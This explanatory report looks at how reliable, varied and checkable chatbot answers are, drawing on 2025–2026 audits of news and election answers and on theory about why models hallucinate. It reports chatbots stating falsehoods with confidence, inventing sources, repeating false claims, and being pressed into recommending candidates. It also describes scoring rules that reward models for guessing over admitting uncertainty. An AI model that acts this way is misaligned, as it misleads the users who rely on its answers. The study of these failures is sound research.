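# Reliability, Homogeneity and Verifiability of Information from Conversational AI Systems

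## What does it mean for a chatbot's answers to be reliable, varied and checkable?

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a language model that people use through a chat window, often with web search attached. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A user types a question in ordinary language and gets back anything from a sentence to several pages of prose. The language model generates this text a small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing.

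Many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a search engine, a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. Researchers study whether the answers are true (reliability), whether a reader can check them (verifiability), and how similar they are across users and across different companies' systems (homogeneity). All three depend on how a chatbot produces an answer.

### From question to answer

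Suppose someone asks a chatbot which river is the longest in the world. Most reference works list the Nile, at about 6,650 kilometres. But geographers disagree about where large rivers begin and end, and in 2007 Brazilian researchers announced that they had measured the Amazon as longer.

A chatbot's language model is first trained to predict the next word. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and run it over web pages, books and other text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the developers' software adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each point is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. On average this penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten passages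 that begin "the longest river in the world is the" continue with "Nile", a network gets the lowest average penalty by giving "Nile" a probability of 0.9.

This stage therefore trains the model to match what people wrote, whether or not it was true. A popular misconception gets a high probability, just as a popular fact does. A fact that appears on only a handful of pages has little effect on the model, which may produce a likely-looking name or number instead. Researchers call a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. The training text also contains nothing about events after it was collected. This stage makes models more alike too, because rival companies draw on much of the same public text and their models learn similar word frequencies from it. It also makes answers hard to check, because nothing in the finished network reliably links "Nile" to the documents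 it came from.

A network at this stage continues text, so it might follow the river question with four more quiz questions. Preference training, which comes after the first stage, teaches it to answer questions by rewarding answers that human raters, or models imitating them, prefer. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate model learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. For mathematics and programming, they also use automatic graders that test whether a result is right, but few everyday questions have such a grader.

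Raters can only reward what they notice. A rater who has not looked up the length of the Nile has no basis for favouring 6,650 kilometres over 6,150, and may well favour the answer that sounds more confident. Rating also reduces variety, because everyone who uses the model gets answers shaped by the same pool of raters and written guidelines. An unusual but valid reply may lose to the typical one every time. Whether an answer about the Nile also mentions the Amazon may depend on whether those raters liked caveats.

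When the user sends the question, the chatbot may search the web. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually from the web, and adding them to the model's input before it writes its answer. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and software copies extracts from them into the text that the model continues. The model's next-token probabilities then depend on those extracts as well as on its training, so the chatbot can give yesterday's football score. Retrieval also makes real citations possible, because the system has pages to link to.

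Retrieval introduces new problems. The query can miss the best source, or the page it finds can be wrong. The model can combine two pages into a statement that neither contains, or link a sentence to a page that does not support it. Retrieval can also reduce the variety of what people read, for example when thousands ask about the longest river and the search engine ranks the same three pages first each time.

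The last step is sampling, the random choice of each token from the model's probabilities. The network gives every candidate token i a raw score z_i, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T, the "temperature", is a setting that the company or developer chooses. If "Nile" has probability 0.9 and "Amazon" 0.1 at T = 1, and no other token is possible, one user in ten will get "Amazon". Halving T squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. "Nile" then has probability 0.988 and "Amazon" 0.012, so answers are more alike and only about one user in eighty gets "Amazon". Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but it also makes unlikely tokens, which are sometimes wrong, more common.

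Each token the model chooses influences the ones after it. If it samples "Amazon", the next sentences will probably give the Amazon's length and reasons for choosing it. Many current chatbots reason at length and run searches before giving the visible answer. This gives them a chance to correct a bad start, although the reasoning also consists of sampled tokens.

The user sees only one sampled answer. A model that gave "Nile" a probability of 0.99 and one that gave it 0.6 can produce the same sentence, so the user cannot tell how probable the answer was unless the response mentions it. The user can open any links in the answer. If there are none and the user later asks for a source, a chatbot that does not search will generate a reference the same way it generated the answer, and may cite a book that does not exist.

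### Three properties that come apart

Reliability is how often a system's factual statements are true, over a stated set of questions. It belongs to a system and a set of questions together, since a single statement is just true or false. The same chatbot can do very well on capital cities and badly on minor court cases, so a percentage means little until one knows what the testers asked. (Measured error rates do differ enormously from test to test.)

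Verifiability is the degree to which a reader can check each statement in an answer against a source the answer supplies. A link at the end of a long answer provides only weak verifiability if the reader cannot tell which sentences it is meant to support.

Homogeneity is the similarity of answers across repeated runs, users or models. Two answers can make the same claims in almost entirely different words, so some researchers measure epistemic diversity instead of comparing wording. Epistemic diversity is the range of distinct claims about the world that a set of answers contains.

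None of these three properties guarantees another. A chatbot asked who wrote *Middlemarch* may correctly reply "George Eliot" without a link, so a reader who needs to be sure has to look elsewhere. A chatbot might also say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and link to a travel site that makes exactly that claim. Checking an answer against its source tests only whether the two match, so a reader who clicks the link will become more convinced of the false claim.

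Homogeneity is harder to judge because whether it does harm depends on the question. If a chatbot tells every user that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, the uniformity harms nobody. When a question has only one correct answer, variety is a bad sign. If a chatbot gives three different birth years for the same poet in three separate chats, at least two are wrong.

By contrast, historians defend several explanations for the fall of the Western Roman Empire, including invasion, civil war, failing tax revenue and disease, and a short answer can include only some of them. An answer built around invasion might contain only true sentences. But if a million people receive it, they all get the same selection, and none of them could notice this from a single copy. The loss of variety is visible only when someone compares many answers. The question of which river is longest falls between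 these two cases. "The Nile" is a defensible one-line reply, but if everyone gets only that line, they won't learn from it that there is a real dispute about measurement.

Uniformity also makes errors harder to notice. Users who get different wrong dates will see that they disagree when they compare answers, but if they all get the same wrong date, the comparison will reassure them. Asking a second chatbot that makes the same mistake will reassure them too.

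### How a chat answer differs from a results page and an encyclopedia article

A traditional search results page lists documents. Someone who types in the river question might see an encyclopedia entry next to a news story about the Brazilian measurement, each with its publisher's name, and decide which to open. This takes more effort than reading a chatbot's answer, but the reader can see that there are several sources and that they disagree.

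Like a chat answer, a Wikipedia article offers one synthesised text. It is more uniform, since everyone who opens the English article at a given moment gets the same words, so homogeneity predates chatbots. But a Wikipedia article is public, with footnotes, a history page that shows earlier versions and the account behind each change, and a talk page where editors argue. If someone enters the wrong length for the Nile, any reader can spot it and correct it for everybody.

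Like the encyclopedia, a chatbot merges its sources into one text, but usually for a single reader and out of public view. Other people therefore can't catch its mistakes, and a user who does catch one corrects only that conversation. There is also no public edit history, so when a company updates its model, the answer to a question can change overnight with no record of what it was before. This hampers researchers as much as users. Researchers outside the companies cannot read the answers people actually get, so they have to ask their own test questions, collect chats that users choose to share, or rely on what the companies release.

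Search results and chat answers have become less distinct since search engines began placing AI-generated summaries above their links. In the United States, 60% of adults read these summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 people. The summaries have the same weaknesses as chat answers, but the links still appear below them.

### How many people get information this way

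The best international figures on chatbot use come from the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The report draws on a survey of people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 51% of respondents in the six countries with earlier data now use a chatbot every week, up from 18% in 2024 and 34% in 2025.

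Getting information is the most common use of AI. In the week before the survey, 38% of respondents had used AI for this, up from 24% a year earlier and 11% the year before that. They had used it to research a topic (24%), seek advice (20%) and ask factual questions (18%). Simon adds that people who use AI for information report using search engines less as a result. Speed and ease seem to attract people more than accuracy does, since 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources do.

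News is a much smaller part of this. The Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and only 1% call AI their main source of news. Of the youngest respondents, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe; Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in the UK or the US. A third of those who get news from chatbots use them to judge whether a news source is reliable.

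Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily. Searching for information was the most common purpose, at 42%, while 20% had sought medical advice and 13% news. 44% of adults use ChatGPT, which is about nine in ten of all chatbot users, and 24% use Gemini, the next most popular. Because use is so concentrated, a quirk in one company's model can reach a large part of the public at once.

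The companies' own numbers are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which may overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted logins and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could count twice, and that it is unclear whether the company still counts this way. In an interview covered by Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026), Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

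Estimates of how often people use chatbots to look things up also differ. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) describes OpenAI usage data in which about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT sought information, roughly the same share as for writing. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that users had made public, puts the information-seeking share at 34.2% for ChatGPT, 38.3% for Gemini, 42.8% for Grok and 63.3% for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. The gap between the two ChatGPT figures is not surprising, because people do not share their chats at random and the two teams probably defined their categories differently. At ChatGPT's scale, even the lower figure means a very large number of factual answers every week, most of which only one person will read.

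## How often are the answers factually wrong?

Published failure rates for chatbots range from under 5%, on multiple-choice questions about the day's news, to 90%. The 90% comes from a test on elections in which an answer failed if it contained a factual error, was biased or relied on poorly chosen sources. Some chatbots are far less accurate than others, but much of the range comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure.

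### Questions about the day's news

Chatbots with web search do well on clear multiple-choice questions about recent facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them on 2,100 questions about events that BBC News had reported the same day. Over 14 days in February 2026, they collected stories from BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the stories into questions about details such as figures, places and dates. Each question had five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 20%.

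Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%) and GPT-5 (85.0%). GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. At these rates, a Gemini 3 Flash user would get a wrong answer about once in 23 questions, and a GPT-5 user about once in seven.

Ordinary users' questions don't come with a list of possible answers, though. On one day in April, the researchers asked that day's questions with and without the options, and three language models graded the free answers. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The lower average is a better guide to everyday use, but it may still be too high because the questions were worded more precisely than most people's.

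Most of the errors came from the search. The researchers had language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found too little relevant material, and in another 33% it had answered from a page on the same subject that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. A few of the errors are debatable. For example, one BBC article said the India–Bangladesh border was 2,500 miles long, so a chatbot that chose the option matching the standard figure, 4,096 km, was marked wrong.

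Search also explains much of the weak result in Hindi. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, against 89–91% in the other five languages, and every model did worst in Hindi. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but one chatbot found an English page that put the share at 10–12% and answered 10%. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results. BBC Hindi also carries more local stories, and chatbots do worse on those in any language.

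With search switched off, accuracy on the American and Canadian questions dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Lucky guesses inflate these scores. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among five options for the rest, it scores k + 0.2(1 − k) on average, so a score of 51–61% corresponds to a k of about 39–51%. A model can often rule out some options before guessing, which would make k lower still.

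Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that accuracy fell most when the researchers planted a mistake in the question. For example, one article had credited a figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, and the altered question asked what figure the Heritage Foundation had given. The options included "Insufficient information to answer", but a chatbot that matched the number without checking the name would choose 53%. Four models that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days did far worse on these. Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 only 19%, when guessing would give 17%. Claude flagged 78% of the planted errors in its reasoning but still often chose the wrong option.

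People misremember names and mix up events, so this weakness matters. But the researchers designed the mistakes to be subtle and used only 100 English questions per model, so we can't tell from this test how often an ordinary user's mistake causes a chatbot to answer incorrectly.

### Whole answers graded by journalists

A multiple-choice test scores only the option chosen, not the rest of the answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the best-known audit of complete answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters chose the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each broadcaster asked in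 its own working language and told the chatbot to use that broadcaster's sources where possible.

In all, 271 journalists graded answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The results cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it separated fact from opinion, and on whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions that were not in its reporting. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

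Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy, including misquotation (20%), and missing context (14%). The 45% includes accurate answers that had no links, but it was widely repeated as an error rate. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's announcement of the results, describes it as the share of cases in which AI assistants "misrepresent news content".

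The report's appendix gives the raw counts needed to calculate the failure rate under narrower and wider definitions. The last two columns of the table below use only the general accuracy rating, not the separate rating for quotations.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant factual inaccuracy | Any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 50% |
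| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 51% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 46% |
| All four | 45% | 17% | 48% |

Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues overall but the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracy, by a small margin. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 72% of its answers, which accounted for 483 of the 848 such problems in the study. The first column is more useful to someone who wants to check an answer, and the second to someone who only wants to know whether to believe it.

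Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still Pope, weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

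The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the chatbots' names could not remove a general bias against AI answers, although each broadcaster's project team checked the evidence for every significant issue. The results also varied between broadcasters. DW's journalists found accuracy problems in 29% of answers, compared with 20% overall, which could reflect differences in the answers or in how the journalists graded them.

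### Questions about elections

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, was one of several groups that tested chatbots on politics and voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. For Grok, the factual error rate was 52%.

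The 36% counts every answer with at least one error, so the share that got the main point wrong may be smaller. Long answers are more likely to fail because they make more statements. If each statement has a chance e of being false, independently of the others, an answer with n statements contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 2% per statement, an answer of 20 statements has a 33% chance of containing an error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with help from foreign-policy experts and others. Anthropic replied that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

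The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models in June with questions about ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Most of the questions were about practical matters such as registration, identification and postal voting. The researchers first wrote a complete answer to each practical question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgement.

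In English, 29% of the practical answers were flawed. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. De la Fuente and colleagues treat the outdated and wrong answers, 12% in all, as the ones that could seriously mislead a voter. That may be too narrow, because they describe an "incomplete" answer in their grading rules as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

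GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. Across the six models, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Accuracy is probably higher for the country as a whole, since the researchers picked states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being challenged in court. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

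The largest of these projects came from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven services, including Google's AI search summaries. The consultancy took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day. Across all types of question in the sample, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear factual error or a misleading claim.

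Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. ISD also found that ChatGPT's model performed much better than Claude's. In the February news test, however, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had done better than GPT-5. The companies had released newer models by the summer, and the tasks differed, so a ranking from one audit does not reliably predict the ranking in the next.

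### What the companies object to

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the IFPG study for NPR, the US public radio network, the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic pointed out that IFPG had done part of its testing through an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, so the tests may have missed some of the safeguards in the Claude app. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

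OpenAI objected to a different test, run by NPR, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates but four produced lists after NPR pressed them a little. OpenAI said the test was designed to draw out a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That criticism is fair for the recommendations, but it doesn't apply to IFPG's error rates, which came from ordinary search phrases.

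The complaint about APIs matters more, because it applies to much of this research. ISD used APIs for five of its six models, and acknowledges that the apps voters use may have different instructions and filters. Google made the same complaint about a trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims just before publishing fact-checks of them. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. For instance, several models accepted an AI-generated photograph of a broken aeroplane window as real.

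Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then Full Fact's own articles were available for Gemini to find. Settling the matter would require putting the same questions to the app and the API at the same time and publishing both sets of answers.

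### Existing fact-checks and changing answers

Full Fact's reporters asked their questions again after the articles came out. Every model that had misjudged the aeroplane picture now answered correctly. Grok and one Gemini model used the charity's fact-check to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

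This may help to explain why two of the audits seem to contradict each other. ISD included leading questions based on false claims, for example about voting machines and non-citizen voters, and no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues also put false claims into their questions, and GPT-5 accepted 64% of them. Officials and journalists have been rebutting claims about voting machines for years, so a search easily finds a correction. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in stories from that day, so there was no rebuttal to find. If this explanation is right, chatbots are much better at repeating an existing debunking than at producing a new one, and people are most likely to be misled in the first hours of a story.

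Almost all of these audits asked each question only once, so they could not measure how much a chatbot's answers vary. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and have so far graded the replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions range from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

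Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. In the most revealing failures, some chatbots gave an old figure or policy as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A few answers changed materially between runs, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

This kind of instability may not show up in an average score. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly over a month. It might get the same tenth of the questions wrong every day, or it might get every question wrong on three days out of 30. Asking again the next day would usually expose a mistake in the second case but never in the first. Auditors who ask each question only once cannot distinguish the two cases.

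### Wrong answers and missing answers

A chatbot can also fail to answer. In the IFPG study, 32% of Spanish-language responses about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A single accuracy figure combines these non-answers with wrong answers, even though a voter who gets no answer can look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong deadline may miss the vote.

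Researchers therefore often report a second number alongside accuracy. If a model gives C right answers and W wrong ones and declines to answer A times, its accuracy is C / (C + W + A). The second number is W / (W + A), the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. It matters especially in closed-book tests, which measure what a model knows without search. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports both.

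Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 36 wrong and declines four, while a more cautious model gets 50 right, gets ten wrong and declines 40. The first has the higher accuracy, but it gives a false answer to 90% of the questions it does not get right, compared with 20% for the cautious model. Of the questions each model answers, the first gets 63% right and the second 83%. If models are scored only on accuracy, the first ranks higher, so developers have a reason to build models that guess.

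Chatbots seem to be declining fewer questions and repeating more false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. The chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to the EBU and BBC report.

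While false claims doubled, the share of replies that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the remaining replies, the share that repeated the falsehood rose from 37% to 100%. Both good and bad answers increased because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Chatbots were similarly willing to answer in the EBU and BBC study, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions.

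### What has improved since 2024

Answers about elections have become more accurate. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), election officials and other experts rated answers from five models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, in January 2024. Half of the answers were rated inaccurate by a majority of the raters. In the ISD audit two and a half years later, the comparable share was about 12% in English. The questions and graders differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

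States United (2026), an American group that works on election rules and democracy, reports similar results in *AI and Elections*. It examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that accuracy was improving but that answers were often incomplete or inconsistent. The chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

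Suzgun and colleagues compare their results on recent news with those from RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes. The best systems scored about 60% on RealTimeQA in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the best systems scored about 95% on questions only hours old.

The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the BBC, whose journalists graded 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from mid-2025. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini improved most on accuracy, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. ChatGPT's result is unsurprising because both rounds tested the same model, GPT-4o. The comparison may understate the progress because the first round used paid versions of three of the four chatbots, while the second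 used only free ones.

The 45% figure from the EBU and BBC study therefore describes free products from mid-2025, and their makers have since replaced the models behind them. The IFPG answers, from October 2026, are the most recent, and about one in seven of the answers about how to vote was still wrong or out of date.

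## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

Many of the wrong answers in these audits came from poor searches or old information, but a chatbot can also invent a fact when it lacks the relevant information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

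Kalai works at OpenAI, as did two of his three co-authors. In April 2026 the team published a fuller version of its explanation in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning to predict text produces false statements even when all the training text is true, and that the way developers score models then rewards guessing.

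### From writing text to judging it

A model that has only learned to predict text rarely misspells a word but often gets birthdays wrong. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with the easier task of judging whether a finished text is valid. Any language model can be used for this second task, because it assigns a probability to every text, and texts above some cut-off can be counted as valid.

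Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. Half the items in the judging test are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are false texts picked at random. The cut-off is 1/|E|. If err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of test items the model misjudges, and err is the chance that a text it writes is false, then

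err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises in both ways of misjudging a text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the text at least twice as often as the text appears in the test. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts that make up a share b of the training distribution, and therefore b/2 of the test. A calibrated model also puts about b of its own output below the 1/|E| cut-off. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for very little of it.

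The two correction terms are often small. |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The other term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Training pushes δ towards zero, because if the two shares differed, scaling every probability above the cut-off by the same factor would reduce the training penalty. Calibration here means matching the frequencies in the training text, so a small δ doesn't mean that a chatbot's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

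Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. The best it can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. When used to classify dates as valid or invalid, it therefore rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, almost identical to this bound.

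The model's probabilities in this example accurately reflect its uncertainty, but the user sees only one sampled date. Obituaries and biographies state birthdays without hedging, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a prediction, we need to know how often a model will face a fact that was not in its training data. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often something new will come up. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

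Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from text prediction should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For country capitals, which all appear many times, the predicted minimum is zero. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N. min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for sampling error and matters more than the "20%" example suggests. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion training examples but less than 8% for a million.

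The errors are mainly about people who do not appear in the training data at all. A model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, and these singletons only provide an estimate of how often unseen people will come up. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the fact that an unseen person's birthday has no effect on training. The birthday can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training has finished, so no training method can predict it.

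The minimum cannot be much higher either. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gives an earlier, simpler version of the theorem, describes a calibrated model that errs at close to this rate. The model memorises the facts it has seen and otherwise picks unseen statements at random.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each question has one right answer that follows no pattern, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. The first assumption favors the model, since falsehoods in the text would add more errors. The assumption that answers follow no pattern is more restrictive. A surname, for instance, gives some clue to where a person was born, so a model can do better than chance on birthplaces.

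Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on models small enough to control. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, half what the simple version of the rule predicts. This result is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less well calibrated as rare facts increased.

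They then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples to disturb the models' calibration. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% without reducing accuracy. The same treatment made things worse in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition helped those two only at the start of training, and by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and false statements, but they don't show how large the effect is in a modern chatbot. Kalai and Vempala were also the paper's reviewers.

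### Why later training leaves guessing in place

The theorem applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", and it does remove many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make many guesses after this training because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

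Examiners have long known the remedy, which is to take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L from a guess. This is positive only when q is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60% likely to be right, the choice looks like this:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from guessing at 60% | Better choice |
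|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

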